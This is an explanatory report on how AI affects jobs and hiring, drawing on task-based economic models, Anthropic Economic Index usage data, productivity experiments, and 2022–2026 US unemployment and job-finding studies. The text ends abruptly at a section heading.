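Most jobs contain many tasks, and AI's effect on employment depends partly on how its help is spread among them. If a tool speeds up every task slightly, the whole job takes less time. If it removes one task, the worker can spend the time saved on the others, and may do them better.

Imas explains the potential gain with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which the value of a person's work depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. A consultant whose analysis is excellent but whose presentation is incomprehensible produces little of value. Suppose a consultant spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks. If AI takes over one, the consultant has 13.3 hours for each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to the time spent, each of the three improves by a third, and their combined contribution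 is multiplied by (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Total output rises even if the AI does its task only half as well as the consultant did.

That assumption is generous, since a third more time with a client rarely makes the advice a third better. Still, the model shows why automating one part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. Whether the firm then wants more consultants depends on customer demand. Imas also notes that employers have more reason to automate a job with few tasks, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers, who mostly drive, than about consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores.

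Employment records from before the spread of generative AI support the distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify what US firms used AI for and which of their employees' tasks it resembled. Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers relied on differences in where firms had long recruited. Firms that had hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more easily.

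Hampole and colleagues found that when AI could do more of an occupation's tasks on average, that occupation's share of a firm's jobs fell by about 14.5% over five years. When the exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. Both figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between jobs. The researchers contrast a customer-service chatbot, which can affect most of an agent's tasks, with software that only files expense reports. They found only modest effects on overall employment, partly because firms that adopted AI grew. Generative AI can do a wider range of tasks than the systems they studied, so its effects may be less concentrated.

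### Which workers gain when part of a job disappears

Automation can change who works in an occupation as well as how many people do. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the outcome depends on whether automation removes the easy tasks or the hard ones. They assume that workers must be able to do every task that remains in their occupation. Hard tasks therefore keep untrained people out, and the resulting scarcity of workers raises the pay of those who can do them.

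If automation removes the easy tasks, the average difficulty of the job rises. Fewer people qualify for it, and their pay goes up. For example, computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping that accounting clerks did and left them with more problem-solving, which requires training. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

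If automation removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, and pay tends to fall. Stock and inventory clerks used to compare goods with specifications and calculate prices. Computers took over much of that work, leaving the clerks to count, weigh and shelve the stock. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, and their hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, who needed a detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. The result was lower wages "but many more drivers", which was bad for those who had spent years learning the streets.

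Autor and Thompson tested the argument on 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They identified expert tasks by their vocabulary, assuming that specialised work needs words that are rare in ordinary use and typical of one field. Occupations that lost easy tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs, while those that lost hard tasks tended to do the opposite. Separately, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained also tended to shrink.

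They acknowledge that the decline in accounting clerks could also have happened because customers did not want much more bookkeeping as it became cheaper. In that case, e would have been below 1, while their model assumes it is above 1. The inventory clerks fit the expertise argument better, because a rise in demand alone would normally have pushed their pay up. These changes also took almost 40 years. In the first few years after a hard task disappears, employers may not yet have rewritten their job requirements, and the new applicants may not yet have appeared.

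AI developers have some choice over which kinds of task their tools remove. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation that employs 161,000 people in the United States at median pay of $79,000 and requires demanding training and certification. One tool uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct every step, so that an untrained person can do the work. Another requires a trained mechanic to send it photographs and measurements, then advises on what to test and completes the paperwork. An airline could use either to keep its planes flying. The first would open the job to many more people and reduce the value of a mechanic's training, while the second would make that training more useful.

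In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans questions this hopeful view of the second tool. He points out that expertise normally earns more when it is scarce, so a tool that gives more workers an ability also tends to reduce the value of that ability. If the advice let an average mechanic find faults that only the best could find before, the airline would have less reason to pay the best extra.

### Knowledge from books and knowledge from practice

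Beginners and experienced staff in the same occupation know different things, which could explain why AI would affect them differently. Codified knowledge, such as the rules of accounting or the syntax of a programming language, can be written down and taught. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentors and seeing many real cases. A new graduate has plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge.

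Language models learn from text, so they are likely to be best at what people have written down. At a law firm, a junior might spend a day drafting a lease from standard clauses, and a partner might spend an hour correcting it, knowing from past negotiations which clauses this landlord will give up. If AI produces the draft in a minute, the partner can handle more leases, and the firm no longer needs the junior to draft them. AI then substitutes for the junior and complements the partner. The firm might still hire juniors because it will need new partners in ten years, but each firm has an incentive to let its competitors train them.

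The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests for this pattern. It measures an occupation's reliance on codified knowledge mainly by the formal education required, and its reliance on tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training required. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

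However, the evidence about beginners is weak. Once the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relationship between codified knowledge and beginners' employment was no longer statistically significant, so it could reflect any problem that affected graduates in those years. The relationship between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remained after the same adjustment.

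Some codified knowledge is difficult, such as tax law, which is almost entirely written down. An AI system that mastered tax law could remove the hardest part of a tax adviser's job. By Autor and Thompson's argument, this would open the occupation to people with less training, so the beginners who benefited might not be the graduates who had expected those jobs.

A more direct objection is that AI can pass on experience to novices. In the customer-support study, the assistant learned from recorded conversations of successful agents, which allowed it to pick up practices that no one had put in a manual. Novices gained most from it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a similar result from e-commerce, where inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. At Alibaba, too, the weakest agents improved most.

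Help of this kind could make juniors more attractive to employers. Suppose a novice earns 70% of a veteran's wage and solves two-thirds as many problems. Each problem the novice solves then costs the employer 5% more than one the veteran solves. If AI raises the novice's output to 90% of the veteran's and does nothing for the veteran, each problem costs 22% less with the novice than with the veteran. The employer then has a reason to replace veterans with novices, unless the AI can solve the same problems without the novice.

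Novices do not always benefit from AI. *Verified, not generated* suggests that AI narrows performance gaps when it brings expertise the user lacks, or when its answers are reliably good. It can widen those gaps or do harm when users have to judge the answers themselves. Consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less. A junior employee can therefore produce better work with AI now but fail to develop the judgement their employer will want later.

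*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the situation of new graduates. Participants taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and others with traditional materials. Those with AI did better on average, but the gains were very uneven. They depended on skill in getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them, and participants who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who would benefit. Giving people diagrams of how the main concepts fit together reduced the differences, so employers may be able to help more of their juniors benefit.

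All of these experiments measure effects on people who already have a job or a place on a course. Large gains for novices could lead an employer to hire more of them in place of expensive experienced workers, or to employ fewer novices because each one does more. Only hiring data can show which option employers have chosen.

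## How AI is used at work

Records of how people use AI show how much work they hand over to it and how much they still do themselves with its help. This comes earlier than the decisions by employers that show up in hiring data. The best-known records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic analyses samples of conversations with its model Claude.

### Handing a task over or getting help with it

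A model classifies each sampled conversation as one of five types, two of which count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user sets a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little further exchange. In a feedback loop, Claude also does the work, but the user sends it back with comments or results.

The other three types count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user and Claude develop something together over several rounds. In validation, the user has done the work and wants Claude's comments on it, and in learning, the user wants an explanation.

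In its January report, Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for Claude.ai, its chat service:

| Month of the sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Automation overtook augmentation in August 2025, which suggested that better models were leading people to delegate more. By November, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic thinks new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude in several rounds. It still sees a slow underlying shift towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% in February 2026. Chat use has stayed fairly evenly divided between the two, and four readings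 are too few to establish a trend.

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API). The software sends the requests, and often no person reads the replies. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through the API was automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Much of the API use is coding, but office work such as processing documents, managing email and scheduling made up 13% of API records by November. Companies also use the API to answer customers' questions about bills and payments.

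In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in the API fell sharply between November and February. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that companies delegated less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounts for a growing share of API traffic, and it splits coding work into many small requests, each classified separately.

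The same shift in coding affects the chat figures. Suppose 45 of 100 chats are automated, and ten of those are coding requests that move to Claude Code. The automated share of chats then falls from 45% to 39% (35 of 90), although people delegate as much as before.

People give agents such as Claude Code more freedom. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even for the same kind of work. When the output is a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork session takes 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session contains a single instruction. Most of the difference remains when the products run on the same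 model, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

People who use AI agents rarely hand over every decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the important decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and to classify each as made by the user or by Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

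Whether a session in which AI writes code counts as automation depends on the user's job. A programmer whose job is to write code has handed most of that work to the AI. An accountant who could not program before can now get a working script by describing the rules it must follow, without handing over any existing work.

### How far to trust the conversation records

The Index covers one company's users, who differ from the workforce. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while those occupations employ about 4% of US workers. In the same sample, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so fewer than half could have been for work. The split between automation and augmentation covers all conversations, including personal ones and coursework.

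AI companies' records differ on which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared the tasks that people bring to Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, using a common list of 332 activities. The correlations between the companies' figures ranged from 0.08 to 0.38, where 1 means a perfect match. Part of the mismatch may come from real differences between users, but much of it seems to come from how the companies label conversations.

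The labels also depend on fine distinctions. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, but another reader might call that task iteration and count it as augmentation rather than automation. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is reassuring, but code changes are easy to identify. The logs can't be used to determine who made a decision, because a user may have thought a plan through for an hour before typing one line.

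Conversations are also a poor count of work. Bick and colleagues show that the number of chats about a task is the product of three things:

chats = how common the task is × the share of workers who use AI for it × the chats needed each time

Suppose as many people draft contracts as translate letters, and half of each group uses AI. If a contract takes ten chats and a letter takes one, drafting contracts will look ten times as important as translating letters in a count of chats.

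*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of Copilot conversations, separates the activities AI assists from those it performs, which can be quite different. When an office worker asks how to fix a printer, the AI assists with operating equipment but performs the work of a trainer. The study uses this distinction to predict which occupations will delegate tasks to AI and which will use it as an assistant. It also finds that AI is most successful at gathering, processing and communicating information.

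Even a perfect count of the tasks people delegate to AI would not measure job losses. When an employer has Claude read and enter data, it probably replaces work a clerk used to do, but when Claude drafts a lecture, the teacher still has to deliver it. People also delegate some tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 82% said AI had widened the scope of their work.

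### What workers report

A survey can reach people who never use AI, who are missing from AI companies' records. Bick and colleagues use the Real-Time Population Survey to calculate, for each task, what share of the workers who perform it regularly use generative AI for it. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and designing computer systems (60%). It was zero for several tasks, including driving vehicles at work and collecting samples from patients.

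AI adoption in the survey is "widespread but shallow". In about four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but in fewer than 3% of tasks, at least half of the people who do the task use AI for it. Use is less concentrated in the survey than in the Index. The ten largest activities make up between 46% and 61% of use in the three companies' chat data, but only 22% in the survey.

People who do the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it. The task explains about 11% of the variation in use. Adding stable differences between individuals raises this to 44%, but age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase. Experience with AI may be part of the reason. Among current users in similar jobs, those who had already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks. Enthusiasts tend to start early, which could account for some of that gap,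 but workers whose other tasks suit AI are also more likely to use it for any given task. Use may therefore keep spreading within jobs even if the models stop improving.

The survey can't show how much of this is automation, because it asks workers which tasks AI helps them perform. A lawyer who has AI write a whole contract and one who has it check a single clause give the same answer. Workers may also not notice AI built into other software. And if a company's chatbot answers billing questions without a human agent, no worker reports using AI for that task. Worker surveys therefore tend to miss the most complete automation, which company records of API traffic are more likely to show.

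### Experiments on speed and quality

It is hard to tell from usage data whether AI makes people better at their work. The most influential evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 agents who answered customers' technical questions by chat for a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. It did so in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it.

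Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices solved 30% more. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The company began the rollout in late 2020 with a version of GPT-3, which came out two years before ChatGPT, so the assistant was much weaker than the tools companies can buy now.

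In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 graduates in professional jobs short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use an early version of ChatGPT. That group took 40% less time, and evaluators rated its work 18% higher. The gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Many participants submitted the chatbot's text with little editing, so part of the narrowing probably reflects the chatbot's writing more than any improvement in their own.

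Later experiments have tested tools that do more of the work themselves, with less uniform results. In 2025 the research organisation METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor, which includes an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested that AI did speed programmers up, but many held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made the size of the gain hard to estimate. The original slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them.

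In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested an AI voice agent that does a whole task, the job interview. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a human recruiter or the agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in both cases, so the agent replaced them only for the interview, which fits the division of labour in the Claude Code sessions. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month.

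### The novice puzzle

Hiring has weakened most for young people in jobs exposed to AI. This is surprising because AI helped the least skilled people most in the customer-support and writing experiments, which might have led employers to want more beginners. If AI is part of the cause, several explanations could reconcile the two findings.

Experiments measure how much novices with AI gain relative to people without it. Once every applicant has the same tool, it gives none of them an advantage, and if customers bring no more problems than before, the employer needs fewer workers.

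This does not explain why employers would do without novices rather than veterans, since novices now produce more for their pay. The likely reason is that employers who want fewer staff find it easiest to leave vacancies unfilled, which shuts out novices even if they would have gained more from the tool than veterans.

Newer tools may instead do the novice's whole task. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes two of the cases. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules. Another decided that it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question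 in the results by writing and defending such queries. These are anecdotes from an AI company's own customers, but they show how a boss can take over a task that a junior would have done. Customer support may be changing similarly, now that companies use AI to answer some of the questions that the novices in the 2020 study answered with its help.

Agents may also be more useful to people who already know the work. In the Claude Code study, a model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices had a success that could be confirmed from the transcript, such as code passing its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Each instruction from an expert also led the agent to take more than twice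 as many actions as one from a novice.

This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support, but the evidence is weaker. Users were not randomly assigned, and the model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so people who express themselves clearly may score higher on both. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, regardless of age. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a graduate who understands a subject well could do nearly as well as a veteran.

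Changes at Anthropic may show where the use of AI at work is heading. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has hired a smaller share of junior technical staff as its agents have done more. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Managers now look more for judgement and autonomy when they hire. However, few employers resemble Anthropic, and a fast-growing AI company might have hired more senior people anyway.

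Employers could also be acting on what they expect from AI. In Anthropic's June survey, more than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The respondents were frequent Claude users, who are not typical, but almost a quarter of them worked in management. A manager who expects junior colleagues to lose their jobs has a reason to leave a junior post empty before any AI tool can do the work.

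Part of the puzzle may arise because the studies cover different groups. "Novices" in the customer-support study are people new to the job, who might be 45, while the hiring studies cover people in their early twenties, some with several years' experience. The AI assistant in the customer-support study could also learn from records of the best agents' conversations, while a law firm or a bank may have no comparable record of how its best people work.

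Anthropic first released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025, and most companies began using agents later. Agents could have deepened a fall in junior hiring in 2025 and 2026, but they cannot have started one that was already under way in 2022 or 2024.

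## Total employment and unemployment since 2022

In November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% while employers' payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Economists had expected a gain of 86,000. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, fell to 61.8%.

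A single month's payroll figure is unreliable. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions had just cut 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals, many times the November loss. As recently as late September, Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* that the year's recovery had regained some momentum. Payrolls have grown by an average of 71,000 a month over 2026, slow compared with previous years.

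### Low unemployment without job growth

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, that is unemployed. It can therefore fall when people stop looking for work. Suppose 4.1% of a labour force of 170.2 million, or 6.98 million people, were unemployed. If 178,000 of them gave up looking and nobody gained or lost a job, the rate would fall to 4.0%.

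*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. Some of those who left had not given up hope of finding a job. When a 66-year-old retires and an unemployed person takes over the post, unemployment also falls, even though no job has been created.

When the labour force is barely growing, it takes few new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, told Xinhua that payrolls had grown by an average of 47,000 a month over the past three months. He said that, with net immigration near zero, most estimates imply this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. If the labour force were growing by 150,000 a month instead, the same job growth would leave about 100,000 more people unemployed every month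 and raise the unemployment rate by about 0.7 percentage points in a year.

If AI reduced demand for workers while the supply of workers also fell, job growth could stop and unemployment could still stay at 4%. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics thinks the lack of job growth is entirely due to supply, because employers cannot create many jobs when most people who want one already have one. But employers who are short of workers usually bid up wages, and Rainey reports that hourly pay rose by only 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. Demand for workers has probably weakened too, though the pay figures alone do not show why.

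The pattern of job losses in November does not point to AI either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing 13,000, while financial activities, where AI use is much more common, lost 5,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Economists look for AI's effect by comparing workers with different levels of exposure to it, but two institutions have reached conflicting results. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen slightly less since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed fifth (0.85 percentage points). Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People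 in these occupations are not losing or leaving their jobs faster than before, but those who become unemployed take longer to find new ones.

Both comparisons start in 2022, so the choice of period is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Age might explain some of it, because SIEPR compares simple averages for workers of all ages, which would dilute an effect concentrated among the young. But age cannot explain all of it, because Kaymak also finds a larger rise in exposed occupations as a whole.

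The exposure scores are a more likely explanation. SIEPR used the Felten scores, which are based on the abilities an occupation requires, while Kaymak looks at the tasks it involves. Even two task-based scores can pick out quite different workers. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) compared the scores by Eloundou and colleagues with a ranking based on actual use of Claude. Each ranking puts roughly 20% of US private employment in its most exposed group, but only 10% is in both groups, so switching between the rankings replaces about half of the workers classed as most exposed.

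The way researchers express the change also matters, because office workers usually have lower unemployment to begin with. When the flows into and out of unemployment are in balance,

unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and f is the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who find work each month. The figures below are invented, but they show how a larger fall in job finding can produce the same rise in unemployment.

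| | s | f before | f after | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 0.6% | 24% | 18% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Less exposed workers | 1.5% | 28% | 24% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

Unemployment rises by 0.8 percentage points in both groups, but job finding falls by a quarter among exposed workers and by a seventh among the others. Relative to its starting level, unemployment also rises about twice as much among exposed workers. SIEPR's finding of equal rises is therefore compatible with Kaymak's finding that exposed workers now search for longer. It is harder to reconcile with a larger rise in exposed workers' unemployment rate, unless the two studies measure different occupations or Kaymak compares proportional rises.

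Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 study for Anthropic falls between the two. Their measure of observed exposure gives full weight to automated use of Claude and half weight to use that assists a person. By this measure, AI covers 75% of computer programmers' work, the highest of any occupation, and none of the work of cooks or lifeguards.

One study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose occupations had no measurable exposure. Unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The two groups also differ greatly in pay and education, which weakens the comparison. Exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed.

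### Why people take longer to find work

Research from the Richmond Fed supports Kaymak's finding of slower job searches. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, August 2026) ranks occupations by how far their tasks overlap with the technology described in AI patents. Programmers, financial analysts and engineers score high, and construction workers and personal care aides score low. For decades, the rate at which unemployed people found work rose in good times and fell in recessions, with little difference between levels of exposure. Since 2023, it has fallen most for people from highly exposed occupations.

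Since late 2022, finding a job has become harder mainly for workers who are rarely unemployed, which is unusual in a weak labour market. Borovičková and Macaluso separate workers who almost always have a job from those who are strongly attached to work but unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and by 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, it fell by 19 and 10 points. The rate fell only modestly for new entrants to the labour market, which is surprising if AI mainly keeps beginners out of work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also finds no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

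A companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), estimates how much each group contributed to the overall decline in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. The rate includes people who stopped looking for work. Workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the decline. Workers from highly exposed occupations who had been steadily employed had the largest fall of any group, but they account for at most a third of the decline because few of the unemployed are in this group. AI's share should be smaller still, because the general slowdown would presumably have affected these workers even without AI.

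Borovičková and Macaluso think AI is the main cause of the extra difficulty exposed workers face. They say a similar gap opened only once before, briefly, in the early 2000s, and they link it to the spread of personal computers. But the dotcom boom, which had employed many programmers and engineers, had just collapsed. Technology companies were also cutting back after a boom in 2022 and 2023. A slump in the technology industry could have produced both gaps, so the earlier gap fits that explanation at least as well as it fits automation.

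The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that the long-term unemployed, people out of work for six months or more, make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic in most age and education groups. It also finds that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025. People with four years of college or more are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but the gap is shrinking.

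The studies so far can be compared side by side:

| Study | How it ranks occupations | Finding for exposed workers since 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SIEPR | Abilities that AI has demonstrated | Unemployment rose slightly less than for others |
| Kaymak | Tasks exposed to AI's capabilities | Unemployment rose more, through slower job finding |
| Anthropic | Tasks for which people use Claude at work | Unemployment rose slightly more, but not significantly |
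| Borovičková and Macaluso | Overlap of tasks with AI patents | Job finding fell more |

The evidence for slower job finding is stronger than the evidence for a larger rise in unemployment. Neither Kaymak nor the Richmond Fed can tell from these comparisons alone whether employers stopped hiring because of AI or because of something else that affected the same occupations.

### Claims for unemployment benefits in California

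California has many technology companies, so it should be one of the first places where AI causes layoffs. The California Policy Lab and the state's employment department track new claims for unemployment benefits by occupation. Their *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. These occupations' share of all claims had not risen significantly from its pre-pandemic level either.

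Within the state, however, Hyman and colleagues found that unemployment claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure hardly changed. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they were high across the state in information and professional services. One would expect AI to displace workers first in that region and those industries, but technology companies had also hired most eagerly there during the pandemic, so the location of the layoffs does little to show whether AI or the earlier hiring caused them.

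The September update shows no sign of worsening. The three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% to 49,900 using potential exposure, and by 9.1% to 65,300 using observed exposure. But like all claims data, the tracker misses hiring freezes, the problem Kaymak's findings point to.

### How large an effect could stay hidden

A finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out effects too small for the study to detect. Anthropic estimates that its comparison would detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point between exposed and unexposed workers. The most exposed quarter of the labour force is about 42 million people, so one point is roughly 420,000. If AI had put that many people out of work, national unemployment would be about 0.25 points higher, and the study might not have detected the effect.

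Even this may understate the number of jobs lost, since not everyone who loses an exposed job becomes unemployed. If only half did, about 840,000 jobs could disappear before the comparison detected the loss. Graduates looking for a first job are even harder to assign to an occupation, because the household survey records unemployed people's previous occupation and they have none.

The large effects in some forecasts would be easy to see in unemployment figures. Anthropic gives the example of a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI doubles from 3% to 6%. This has not happened. If everyone in the most exposed tenth of occupations lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would reach 43%, and the national rate would rise from 4% to 13%.

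However, a loss as large as the payroll data suggest for workers aged 22 to 25 could be hard to see in total employment. Crane and Soto converted the relative decline found by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors into about 475,000 jobs. They call the conversion crude, and it treats a gap between groups as if it were a net loss.

### Employment in the most exposed occupations

Counting jobs avoids some of these difficulties, because an unfilled job is missing from the total whatever happens to the applicant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). If they had grown as fast as total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs.

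Employment fell most among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople. The total decline would be larger without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast. But computers and self-service had been reducing the need for secretaries for decades before generative AI, so some of this decline would have happened anyway. Crane and Soto explain that the annual occupational survey's published figures average three years of surveys, so a change from one May to the next partly reflects earlier events.

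Programming is a better test because people use AI for it so heavily. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the Current Population Survey to track "coders", a group that includes software developers, web developers and database administrators. The group makes up about 3.7% of US employment. It grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

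Some of this slowdown came from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. To exclude this effect, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of coders as it grew or shrank. For example, an industry with 1,000 employees, 50 of them coders, would be expected to have 52 coders after growing by 4%. If it still has 50, the missing two count as a shock to the occupation. On this basis, coders' employment growth has been about three percentage points a year lower since November 2022, which adds up to about 500,000 jobs over three years.

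Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders probably found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that cheaper software creates elsewhere. And firms may have held back on hiring before AI made programmers more productive, because they expected that it would.

The timing raises further doubts. Coders were already falling behind their industries by about 1% a year before ChatGPT. The gap began to widen much faster only in mid-2024, which fits the spread of better AI tools. But a formal test puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made software development more expensive, because firms had to deduct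 its cost over several years. The researchers found the same slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less. But when they made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates lost statistical significance.

Demand for programmers has since recovered somewhat. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that software postings on the site rose by almost 15% between the release of Claude Code in late February 2025 and mid-2026, while all postings fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, which implies that they were about 37% below it when the recovery began.

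The recovery extends beyond software. From May 2022 to May 2026, job postings generally fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but in the last of those four years they also recovered most in those occupations. One explanation is that coding agents have made software cheaper and demand has responded strongly to the lower price. Another is that the occupations where postings had fallen most had the most room to rebound. The first explanation has some support, since 37% of the increase in software postings came from jobs with AI in the title. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase, so beginners have benefited much less.

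### The missing white-collar jobs

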